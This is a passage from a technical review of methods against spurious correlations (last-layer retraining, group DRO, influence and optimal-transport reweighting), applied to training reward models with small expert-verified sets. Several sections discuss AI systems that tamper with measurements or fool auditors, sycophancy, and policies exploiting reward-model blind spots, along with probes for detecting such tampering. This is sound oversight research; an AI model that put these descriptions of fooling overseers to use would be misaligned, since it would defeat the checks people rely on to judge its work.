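DFR matches group DRO on these datasets without using group labels on the training data. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy is lower, at 74.7% compared with 77.7% for group DRO.

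The details of the procedure matter, as this table of worst-group accuracies from Kirichenko and colleagues shows.

| Variation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| No penalty on the weights | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| Balanced set drawn from the training data | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| All layers retrained from scratch on the balanced set | 35.6% | 77.8% |

Averaging three refits also helped, raising the CelebA result from about 85% for a single refit to 88.6%. A balanced set works less well when it is made of training images, because the network has already fitted them and their features differ from those of new images in the same group.

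### Why one layer can be enough

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ordinary training learns the true feature but gives it too little weight. Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the last layer gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 3, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the network classifies it as a landbird. In a balanced set, the background matches the bird only half the time, so it doesn't help predict the label, and refitting the last layer on that set shifts the weight to the bird. Adding the two contributions is a fair simplification, because on Waterbirds the network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

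When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds test images with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a network trained on the usual mix, and from 38.4% to 94% for one trained without any birds on the wrong background. They also removed the rare groups from the first stage of training and used them only to refit the last layer, which raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA.

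Some of what these networks learned, however, came from pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Without pretraining, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, although it still reached 85.0% on CelebA. ImageNet features with no further training gave 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA. So for Waterbirds, pretraining had already provided most of what the last layer needed.

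The claim also fails when the shortcut is perfect and much easier to learn than the true feature. In one test, each image had a handwritten digit in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half. The task was to recognise the vehicle, but in the training images the digit always predicted it. Refitting the last layer of this network gave about the same accuracy as refitting the last layer of a network trained only on digits, which scored 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the digit predicted the vehicle 99% of the time instead of always, the network learned the vehicles well.

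### Refitting with fewer labels

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar tested how balanced the refitting set must be. They kept its size fixed and replaced examples from the rare group with others of the same class. For CelebA, the balanced set had 92 images from each group, and the set with a quarter as many rare images had 23 blond men and 161 blond women. On average across four datasets, the first quarter of the rare examples produced 67% of the improvement.

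They then dropped group labels from the refitting step. The simplest method refits on all the held-out examples, sampling each class equally often. Another method compares the finished network with a copy saved early in training. The developer obtains labels only for the held-out examples on which the two networks' predictions differ most, which can be as few as 20, and fine-tunes the last layer on them. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

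| Refitting set | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| All held-out examples, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Small random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Examples the network misclassifies | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Examples on which the two networks disagree | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
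| Group-balanced set (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The methods without group labels look better on Waterbirds than they otherwise would, because its held-out images already show each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds. Random selection did surprisingly well, although its CelebA result varied a lot between runs. All the small selections relied on some group labels to choose settings, but LaBonte and colleagues found that 1% of the usual number of labels was enough.

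Much of the gain without group labels came from balancing the classes. This would not help a reward model, because every comparison already contains one better and one worse response. A reward model would need balance between ordinary and misleading cases. MultiNLI is the more relevant dataset because its three classes are equally common, and refitting on all its held-out examples did worse than not refitting.

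Selection by disagreement looks well suited to oversight because it picks examples before anyone labels them, so experts could verify only those. But on Waterbirds, the finished network had learned from correctly labelled rare images. If an overseer's labels taught both networks to rely on appearance, both would confidently approve a polished wrong answer, and the method would not select it for expert review.

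### Remaining reliance on the shortcut

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on classifying photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Coloured patches appear on the skin in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. To get a balanced set, the researchers pasted patches into some malignant images, giving them 60 held-out images in each group.

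| Group | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Refitting raised accuracy on the initially worst group by 21 points. Benign images without patches then became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

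Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of each image affected the result. The refitted layer gave zero weight to 96% of the features, yet the network still responded to the patch on some images. Some of the remaining features responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the patch when one was present. The last layer can only change the weight on such a feature, so it can't keep the response to the lesion and discard the response to the patch.

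After refitting, the network was more accurate on images with patches in both classes. This may be because pasted patches look different from photographed ones, which would give the new layer another shortcut. A developer who wrote artificial misleading answers for a trusted set could create the same problem.

Le and colleagues caution that their maps may be inaccurate and that the result may not extend to other datasets. But Kirichenko and colleagues also found that refitting reduces reliance on a shortcut without removing it. On photographs with swapped backgrounds, an ImageNet network named the background's class instead of the object's 14.8% of the time before refitting and 11.2% after. On images whose shape and texture pointed to different classes, refitting raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on images without the usual textures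 raised it to 81.4%.

### Results with very small sets

Delzer and Bender tried DFR with only eight examples per group. They made two versions of each of four image datasets, one with two rare groups and the other with one. Each rare group made up 1% of the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after refitting.

| Task (spurious feature) | Two rare groups | One rare group |
|---|---|---|
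| Brightness of a small square | 1.8% → 4.8% | 12.0% → 50.0% |
| Smiling or not (strength of a watermark) | 7.3% → 34.1% | 1.0% → 1.5% |
| Blond or not (gender) | 38.2% → 35.8% | 40.6% → 41.8% |
| Cancer in tissue samples (colour cast from the hospital) | 9.2% → 23.0% | 42.1% → 60.5% |

On a fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles under a microscope, they had 93 examples per group, or 372 in total. Worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%, though the smallest group had only about a dozen test images. They also applied group DRO, which can change every layer, to the same trained networks. It had higher worst-group accuracy than last-layer retraining in seven of the nine comparisons.

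The setup of these experiments put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender drew the balanced sets from the training images, which they say probably made DFR less effective. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and refitting changed little. They also used no penalty on the weights and no pretraining. The results are therefore better evidence about which examples to use than about how many DFR needs. A developer should keep verified examples out of all earlier training.

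### Refitting the head of a reward model

For the linear head of a reward model, the procedure would be:

1. Train the reward model on cheap labels as usual, but set some comparisons aside.
2. Freeze everything except the head.
3. Have experts verify which response is better in each comparison set aside.
4. Sort the verified comparisons. A comparison is ordinary if the better response also looks better to the overseer, and misleading if the worse one does. Judge appearance by a majority vote of several overseers, since a single choice may be a slip.
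5. Keep all the misleading comparisons and draw an equal number of ordinary ones.
6. Refit the head, choose the penalty on held-out verified comparisons, repeat with new draws of ordinary comparisons, and average the heads.
7. Test the result on further verified comparisons, and report accuracy on misleading and ordinary ones separately.

For comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the features of the better response minus those of the worse one. With $n$ comparisons in the balanced set, step 6 solves

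$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \sigma(w^\top d_i) + \kappa \sum_j |w_j|$$

The head's constant term cancels. The heads are linear, so averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their scores.

Refitting lowers accuracy on ordinary cases. In a balanced set, appearance favours the better response only half the time, so the head learns to ignore it. But if 5% of all comparisons are misleading, appearance alone ranks the other 95% correctly. Suppose the refitted head ranks 85% of both kinds correctly. Accuracy on misleading comparisons rises from 0% to 85%, while overall accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A developer might accept that loss, because training a policy on the reward will steer it toward answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

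Refitting also changes the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The developer therefore has to rescale the new scores or tune β again.

### Two conditions for success

The truth must first be linearly readable from the frozen features, meaning that some single set of weights can score the better response higher in nearly all comparisons, including misleading ones. A reward model could fail this test, as the skin-lesion network partly did. For example, a feature might track the evidence in plainly written answers but track fluency in polished ones.

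Testing whether the condition holds requires measuring accuracy on new misleading comparisons, because a linear head can fit the trusted set well even if the condition fails. Language models commonly have thousands of features, and when there are more features than comparisons, a linear head can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

Last-layer retraining also requires that the features still carry information about true quality after training on the unverified labels. The image results are encouraging but don't settle whether they will. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the rare groups from training, the bird and the background predicted the remaining labels equally well, so training didn't push the network to discard the bird. Labels from an overseer who is usually fooled do push a network to discard quality, because appearance predicts those labels better. The test with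 digits and vehicles shows that a network can fail to learn the harder feature even when all the labels are correct.

A developer can check for this with little compute by fitting one head on the reward model's features and another on the original language model's, using the same verified comparisons. If the second head does better on new misleading comparisons, training on cheap labels has probably damaged the features, and the developer can use the original ones instead. On CelebA, though, features from before task training gave much worse results.

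### Evidence from reward models

A brief search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that refits a reward model's head on a small verified set and tests it on misleading cases. A related experiment fits probes to a frozen model to detect measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes measurements of its success look good without succeeding.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) includes a setting that would suit such a test. The researchers added a sycophantic phrase, one that flatters or agrees with the user, to the start of 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. If the additions were independent, the phrase appeared only in the preferred response in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 4%. They trained whole reward models on these data and did not refit a head on clean comparisons. They also left the preference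 labels unchanged, so the 4% are more like waterbirds on land than like answers that fooled an overseer.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on whether a linear head could separate truth from sycophancy. Its experiments repeatedly erased the direction in a network's features that carried a shortcut. In a synthetic model, the network rebuilt the shortcut along the direction that carried the true feature, and repeated erasure removed both. In the sycophancy experiment, the two directions barely overlapped, with cosines below 0.1 (0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction). A linear head can more easily drop one feature and keep the other when their directions are this distinct.

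A successful refit may not last once a policy trains against it. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a reward built on eight explicit features, one of which is length. The policy's mean response length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens when the researchers froze the reward, but stayed near 648 when they kept refitting it during training. They refitted it against example responses, which are easier to obtain than verified comparisons, so a developer using a trusted set instead would need experts to keep checking the policy's new answers.

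## What a trusted set must contain

Last-layer retraining works on Waterbirds because the balanced set includes waterbirds on land with correct labels. Experts who check an AI system's answers may not produce comparable examples. If they verify only the answers they find easy to judge, their set may contain no answers that look right but are wrong, or look wrong but are right.

### Mixed sets and easy sets

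A mixed trusted set includes misleading cases with correct labels. An easy trusted set contains only examples on which appearance and truth agree. The earlier batch of 1,000 answers has 950 ordinary cases and 50 misleading ones. If experts verify 200 ordinary answers, a model that tracks quality and a model that tracks appearance both get all 200 right. If they verify 150 ordinary answers and the 50 misleading ones, the model that tracks appearance gets only 150 right.

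Enlarging the easy set doesn't help distinguish the two models, because both fit every added answer. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call the correct generalisation "fundamentally underspecified" when two features agree on all the training data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, likewise note that several cues can explain a dataset equally well, and that many stop predicting the label when the data change.

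What a model learns from an easy set therefore depends on its own tendencies, such as which features it already represents strongly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained to judge whether restaurant reviews were positive, using only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that didn't. The model learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance came up, even though none of the training labels were wrong.

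Easy sets are still attractive because simple cases may be the only ones experts can certify. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research tasks that people can't judge reliably. One option it describes is to train a model on tasks that are easier to supervise and rely on generalisation to the hard ones. Developers would then have to predict how well the model generalises, since nobody can score its work on the hard tasks directly.

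A trusted set containing only misleading cases would also be ambiguous. Every label would be the opposite of what the answer's appearance suggests, so a model that scored answers higher for looking bad would fit the set perfectly.

### Adding verified data to the inequality

The earlier comparison between a truth predictor and an appearance predictor also applies to training on verified and cheap labels together. Let τ be the verified examples' share of the total weight, and let $q$ be the fraction of verified examples that are misleading. The cheap labels carry the remaining 1 − τ, with no extra weight on misleading cases.

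The truth predictor agrees with every verified label, while the appearance predictor disagrees with a share $q$ of them. Leaving out what the two have in common, their losses are

$$L_{\text{truth}} = c + (1-\tau)\pi\varepsilon, \qquad L_{\text{appearance}} = \tau q + (1-\tau)\pi(1-\varepsilon)$$

and truth has the lower loss if

$$\tau q + (1-\tau)\pi(1-2\varepsilon) > c$$

This example uses π = 0.05 and $c$ = 0.08, as before, and assumes that appearance always fools the overseer (ε = 1). The verified examples carry half the weight (τ = 0.5).

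| Misleading share of the verified set ($q$) | Left-hand side | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.025 | Appearance |
| 0.05 | 0 | Appearance |
| 0.21 | 0.080 | Tie |
| 0.50 | 0.225 | Truth |

In the second row, the experts verified a random sample, so misleading cases are as rare there as in the rest of the data. The experts' correct labels on those cases exactly cancel the overseer's wrong ones, so nothing outweighs the extra penalty for learning truth. Even dropping the overseer's labels altogether (τ = 1) wouldn't be enough, because the condition would become $q > c$, and $q$ is 0.05 while $c$ is 0.08. A random verified sample therefore has the same weakness as Waterbirds at normal weight.

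In the first row, the trusted set is easy. Giving it more weight only reduces the weight on the cheap labels, and the left-hand side can't rise above zero while ε is 0.5 or more. The model can then learn truth rather than appearance only if $c$ is negative, meaning that truth is easier to learn.

A developer can raise $q$ by keeping every misleading case that the experts find and discarding surplus ordinary ones, as deep feature reweighting does with images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a similar change in the training data of two models that answer questions about images. The study varied the share of examples on which a shortcut fails, filled the rest of the set with random ordinary examples, and tested the models on types of shortcut absent from the training set. As the share rose, accuracy improved on these unseen types but fell on ordinary examples. Verified misleading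 cases may therefore help with appearances that no expert has examined, but may also reduce accuracy on ordinary work.

### Benchmarks with an easy trusted set

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest early test of an easy trusted set. Its benchmarks replace the overseer's judgment with several automatic measurements of whether an outcome occurred. An answer "looks good" when all the measurements are positive. The misleading cases are fake positives, which look good even though the outcome did not occur. The measurements are wrong on all of these cases by definition, so ε is 1.

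Each of the four datasets has a trusted part, where measurements always match the truth, and a wider untrusted part, where they sometimes don't:

- **Diamond in a vault** consists of short Python programs that may remove a diamond from a virtual vault. The measurements are three properties of the vault after the program has run. Trusted programs use only simple actions that never fool all three.
- **Generated stories** are GPT-4's stories about an AI system with a profit target. The question is whether the money would really be in the company's account, and the measurements are what an auditor would conclude from three checks. GPT-4 answers both. The trusted stories use very simple English.
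- **Text properties** asks whether a passage meets a certain condition. If it does, an editing procedure adds three features to the passage, and the measurements record whether those features are present. Other edits can add similar features for unrelated reasons.
- **Function correctness** asks whether a program solves a problem, with the results of five to ten tests as measurements. Trusted programs have at most four lines, and the researchers removed incorrect ones that passed any test.

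| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted share | Fake positives | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 | 20% | 8% | 350 million |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 11% | 13% | 1.4 billion |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 2% | 7 billion |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% | 2 billion |

The researchers built the discrepancies into fixed datasets, so no model in these experiments learned to tamper. They tested whether a model that predicts the measurements could also be used to find the truth.

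Tampering was kept out of the trusted set for two reasons. First, someone would have to label those cases correctly, and the method should still work if that person can be fooled too. Second, it may be impossible to construct convincing examples while understanding them well enough to label them.

One technique resembles refitting the head of a reward model. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements on both the trusted and the untrusted data, froze it, and fitted a new linear layer, called a probe, to the trusted examples alone. The probe predicts whether all the measurements are positive, which on the trusted examples is the same as predicting the truth.

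Roger and colleagues liken this to Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining. But in the trusted data here, the measurements always match the truth, whereas bird and background vary independently in a balanced set. The model learned to predict the measurements, so its features certainly contain a direction for them. A probe that finds this direction fits the trusted set just as well as one that finds the truth.

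### What the probes learned

Roger and colleagues scored each technique by the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5. So does a technique that responds only to whether all the measurements are positive, because they are all positive in both real and fake positives.

On the stories, probes fitted to the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. Roger and colleagues infer that some feature separating fake from real successes points in the opposite direction to the natural generalisation from the trusted set. One possible reason is that an honest plan to earn money can fail, while a plan to fool the auditor may make positive measurements more certain. A probe that had learned to predict positive measurements would then score the deceptive plan higher.

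A developer who knew the ranking was reversed could flip it, which would turn a score of 0.3 into 0.7. A few verified fake positives would reveal the reversal, but an easy trusted set contains none.

The more successful techniques drew on information outside the trusted set:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering** trains a probe to recognise examples whose measurements contradict each other. Such contradictions can be signs of a failed attempt to tamper, and a successful attempt may have similar features.
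- **Dirtiness probing** separates trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look stranger than real ones.
- **Probing after concept erasure** removes the feature direction that separates positive from negative measurements, then fits a probe to the trusted set. With that direction gone, the probe may have to rely on the truth.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning** leaves the untrusted examples that look good out of part of the training.

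On the diamond dataset, four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines, but Roger and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of how close the techniques came to matching a probe trained on true labels. On the stories, the three listed probing methods beat the baselines, the probe for evidence of tampering did best, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. On text properties, the probe for evidence of tampering and the dirtiness probe beat the baselines but performed well below a probe trained on true labels.

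None of these methods closed much of the gap on function correctness, where the simple baselines did better than the more elaborate techniques. The models were poor at predicting even the test results in this dataset, so the failure may be due more to the models' limited ability than to the choice of trusted examples.

Daniels and colleagues later repeated the experiment on the first two datasets. The probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.985 on diamonds and 0.961 on stories, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 in 2023. They suspect the scores rose because of different random starting points and data order, and they warn against comparing the figures directly.

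The best probe depends on contradictory measurements, so these scores don't show that easy examples are enough. A reward model trained on one verdict per answer has no such contradictions to learn from. Separate checks of an answer's sources, arithmetic and reasoning might supply some, if a misleading answer sometimes fails one of them.

Even contradictions can leave two explanations possible. When Roger and colleagues tested a variant of the stories that stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, the best technique stopped working. They think the probe may learn to predict whether an overseer would find evidence instead of whether tampering happened. When they retrained the whole model to predict evidence of tampering, some versions scored between 0.9 and 0.95.

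Roger and colleagues also explain that upsampling, the usual remedy for spurious correlations, can't work directly in this setting because there are no known cases of tampering to upsample. In the inequality, τ$q$ is zero for every τ when $q$ is zero.

### Keeping both explanations

Instead of letting training pick one explanation, a developer can keep several and choose between them later. Lee et al., in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a set of classifiers that all fit the labelled data but disagree on new inputs, then use a small number of new labels to select one. ACE, the method that Daniels and colleagues propose, works in a similar way. With two classifiers, it runs as follows:

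1. Train both classifiers on the labelled examples, where truth and appearance agree.
2. Find the unlabelled examples on which the classifiers already disagree most, and train each to be more confident in its own answer there.
3. Obtain a few verified labels from the harder data, and keep the classifier that matches them.

Experts can concentrate on cases where the candidate classifiers differ, which uses their time efficiently. But if one classifier tracks truth and the other tracks appearance, those are the misleading cases. Once experts label them, the developer has turned a trusted set of easy cases into a small set that mixes easy and misleading ones.

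On the diamond dataset, ACE came within 0.01 of the best probe, and on the stories it scored well above the simple baselines. It chose between classifiers without verified fake positives, because tampering in these datasets only makes fake outcomes look real. Real outcomes almost always produce positive measurements, so when the classifiers disagree, the one that predicts "no" should be the one that learned to detect real outcomes. Human overseers also reject good work that looks bad, so the more pessimistic classifier won't always be right about their misleading cases.

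ACE also requires assuming a minimum rate at which the two concepts disagree in the unlabelled data. Daniels and colleagues tested minimums of 10% and 50%, and ACE did poorly with the 50% minimum when the true rate was lower. If misleading cases make up 5% of the data, even 10% is too high, and training would force the classifiers to disagree on ordinary answers. The classifiers may also learn to disagree about something unrelated to either truth or appearance.

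### When another feature competes with truth

The more recent *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tests whether training on easy examples carries over to hard ones when another feature is prominent. The easy examples are labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Researchers fitted a linear probe to Llama 3.1 8B's features for these statements, then applied the probe and methods that use no labels to harder tasks.

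One task was to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from a pair. The researchers added a cue to a randomly chosen solution in each pair, so the cue carried no information about which was correct. When the cue was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the cue was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense. The researchers suggest that agreement did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three cues to the model.

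Another task used political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. Even with a prompt about correctness, nearly all the methods, including the probe trained on number statements, made predictions that matched political leaning better than correctness. The only exceptions were ensembles of probes built without labels. Combining methods helped in some tests but not reliably.

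Political leaning did not help the probe predict the labels of the number statements. In an easy trusted set, looking good would predict every label, so training would directly support this competing feature. The experiments are an easier test in that respect, but they cover only prompting and linear probes, and fine-tuning the whole model might generalise differently.

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned reward models on one kind of comparison and tested them on another, using 69 pairs of training and test sets. Some transfers were impressive. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge answers to Python problems was right on 84% of comparisons about US history. Training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

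Other pairs tested whether the model had learned to favour instruction-following itself or something that usually accompanies it. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, the model preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. It also favoured human misconceptions over correct answers. Across all the pairs, 70% of its choices matched those of a rule that picks the more probable text, but only 66% were correct.

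For a benchmark, Clymer and colleagues selected 15 varied pairs of training and test data on which standard fine-tuning generalised badly. Fine-tuning on data of the same kind as the test averaged 94% accuracy. Fine-tuning on only the original training data closed 4 points of the 48-point gap between choosing the more probable text and the model's estimated capability. The best technique, which uses a single direction in the model's features, closed 12 points, but was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 pairs. These averages are unrepresentative because the pairs were chosen for poor generalisation, but they show that a reward model can have the relevant ability and still fail to use it after training on the wrong examples.

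### Whether strong models favour truth anyway

A defender of easy trusted sets could reply that truth is a natural concept for a capable language model because it helps predict many kinds of text, while a particular overseer's blind spots may help predict little. In that case $c$ in the inequality would be negative, and a few easy examples could be enough to point the model to a concept it already has.

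Some evidence supports this. Clymer and colleagues found that larger models generalised better between very different tasks. In *Three Concrete Challenges*, the probe trained on number statements was also tested on ranking safe computer scripts above malicious ones. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one, on the same 0-to-1 scale as the tampering benchmarks. The paper also describes earlier work which found that, for small training sets, training a model on labels it had generated itself could match training it on true labels. The method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another.

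That method works only if the desired concept is salient to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test in which poems containing the word "sun" always counted as better. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters that wasn't told of this preference did no better than guessing. The test doesn't refute the reply, because truth is surely more salient than an arbitrary taste in poems. But truth's salience is not enough if appearance is more salient to the model.

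A model could easily learn to predict human approval instead of the truth. Roger and colleagues argue that a model asked whether the diamond is in the vault may answer whether people would think it is. The text that models learn from contains plenty of human beliefs, but no answers that required more than human understanding. Larger models may also represent those beliefs better. In Clymer and colleagues' experiments, larger models did no better on average on the pairs designed to expose confusions, and their mistakes overlapped more with those made by a rule that picks the more probable text.

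None of these experiments used a current frontier model. The tampering benchmarks used models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the largest model in the other tests had 70 billion. Whether $c$ is negative for today's strongest models remains open, and the answer may depend on the kind of misleading appearance.

An easy trusted set can't answer that question for a particular reward model, because a model that rewards truth and one that rewards appearance would score the same on it. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing generalisation on similar problems where the truth is known. The accuracies of their 7- and 13-billion-parameter models across the 69 pairs correlated at 0.90 and 0.95 with those of the 30-billion-parameter model, so tests on smaller models may help predict how larger ones generalise when the difference in size is modest. But they caution that good average accuracy isn't enough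 for a reward model that will train a policy, because the policy may learn to exploit the cases where the reward model fails.

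## Using verified examples to weight or correct cheap labels

A developer with a mixed trusted set can use its verified examples to guide training on the much larger cheap set, rather than training on them directly, by changing how much each cheap label counts or by changing the label itself. Researchers have tested most of these methods on images, with trusted sets that also carry group labels.

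### Predicting the missing group labels

To supply the group labels that group DRO needs, Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, start from a small set that has them and predict the rest:

1. Train a classifier on the small set to recognise the spurious feature, such as the background in Waterbirds.
2. Run it on every training example to get a probability for each background.
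3. Combine these probabilities with the recorded label. A waterbird whose background is land with probability 0.7 counts 0.7 towards waterbirds on land and 0.3 towards waterbirds on water.
4. Run group DRO with these fractional memberships.

If $p_{ig}$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left[ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_i p_{ig}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right], \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i p_{ig}$$

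The small set can be very small. In the table, which gives worst-group accuracy, 5% of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 images.

| Group labels available | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole validation set | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| 10% of it | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| 5% of it | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| All training and validation data (ordinary group DRO) | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Wrong group labels can make robust training less effective, at least in last-layer retraining. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) found in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* that a method without group labels beat methods that rely on them when only 5% of the group labels were wrong. Fractional memberships may reduce this problem, since an uncertain prediction has less effect on any one group.

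When the labels come from an overseer, step 3 puts polished wrong answers that the overseer approved in the same large group as ordinary good ones, which is the problem described earlier for groups built from cheap labels. A classifier that predicted misleading cases instead would usually reveal the true labels too, so the developer would do better to correct the cheap labels than to give them more weight.

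### Weighting examples by their effect on verified cases

A group weight can't separate right labels from wrong ones within the same group. Group-robust sample reweighting, from Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, gives each example its own weight:

1. Set aside part of the training data, for example 10%, and train the whole network on the rest.
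2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and fit that layer to the held-out examples with equal weights.
3. Measure the loss of each group in a target set that has correct labels and group labels.
4. Estimate how a little more weight on each held-out example would change those losses, with most attention to the worst groups.
5. Lower the weights of examples that raise the losses, raise the weights of those that reduce them, and refit the last layer.
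6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, and keep the version that does best on a separate validation set with group labels.

Step 4 uses an influence function, which estimates the effect of one training example without retraining. For a last layer with two classes, the change in the loss on verified example $t$ per unit of extra weight on training example $i$ is

$$I_{it} = -(1-P_i)(1-P_t)\; y_i\, y_t\; h_i^\top H^{-1} h_t$$

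$P_i$ and $P_t$ are the model's probabilities for the two recorded labels, $h_i$ and $h_t$ are the features, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. When two examples have similar features, more weight on the training example helps if their labels are the same, because the product is negative, and hurts if their labels are opposite.

This is close to what oversight requires. In the earlier batch, the overseer approved 36 of the 40 bad answers that looked good. If the target set contains similar answers with the verified label "bad", those 36 should lose weight and the 4 correctly labelled ones should gain it. But the features must also distinguish polished wrong answers from polished right ones, or the method would reduce the weight of the hundreds of good answers too.

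These experiments split each dataset's usual validation set in half, using one half as the target set and the other for validation. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 87.0% on CelebA, 78.5% on MultiNLI and 71.7% on CivilComments. The average was 82.5%, one point higher than from refitting the last layer directly on group-balanced examples. Leaving out the curvature term lowered the average to 79.4%.

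Qiao and colleagues also flipped up to 40% of the held-out labels at random. Worst-group accuracy barely fell, and on Waterbirds almost all the mislabelled minority images received weights near zero. But they flipped labels only in the held-out data, so the network had learned its features from uncorrupted data. A reward model trained on cheap labels would not have that advantage.

### Weighting by closeness to verified minority examples

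POTER avoids using a model's losses to choose weights. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, developed it because a high loss can mean either a rare example or a wrong label. They also test a kind of label error that resembles an overseer's. Let $\eta_g$ be the probability that an example in group $g$ has the wrong label:

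$$P(\tilde y \neq y \mid g) = \eta_g$$

Under symmetric noise, $\eta_g$ is the same in every group, as with careless slips. Under subgroup-concentrated noise, $\eta_g$ equals some value $\eta$ in the minority groups and zero elsewhere. An overseer who never slips but misjudges a fraction ε of misleading cases produces exactly this pattern, with η = ε. Of the published settings discussed here, subgroup-concentrated noise is the closest to misleading cases.

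POTER compares the training data with a reference set of verified examples:

1. Collect validation images from the minority groups, with correct class labels and group labels. For Waterbirds there are 599, all of them waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.
2. Turn every image into features with a network that has had no training on the task.
3. Within each recorded class, find the cheapest way to move the training data onto the reference data, where the cost of a move is the squared distance between features. This is an optimal transport problem. It resembles moving piles of sand into holes, with a fixed amount of sand in each pile and a fixed space in each hole.
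4. For each training image, compute a number $f_i$ that shows how the total cost would change if that pile held more sand. It is high for images that are far from the reference set or in a crowded region.
5. Weight the images by $f_i$, so that lower values get more weight:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

6. Cap the largest weights, give the classes equal total weight, and train the network once.

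The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are. At τ = 0.5, an image whose $f_i$ is 1 lower than another's gets 7.4 times the weight. With ordinary Waterbirds labels, the average waterbird on land got 10.2 times the uniform weight, and the average landbird on land got 0.3 times. Crowding matters as well as distance, since worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7% when Jo and colleagues replaced $f_i$ with distances to the nearest reference images.

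#### Random errors in every group

The table gives worst-group accuracy under symmetric noise. The figures for Just Train Twice come from an earlier study.

| Labels flipped | Group DRO, Waterbirds | Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | POTER, Waterbirds | Group DRO, CelebA | Just Train Twice, CelebA | POTER, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 84.6% | 90.9% | 89.3% | 82.2% | 90.4% |
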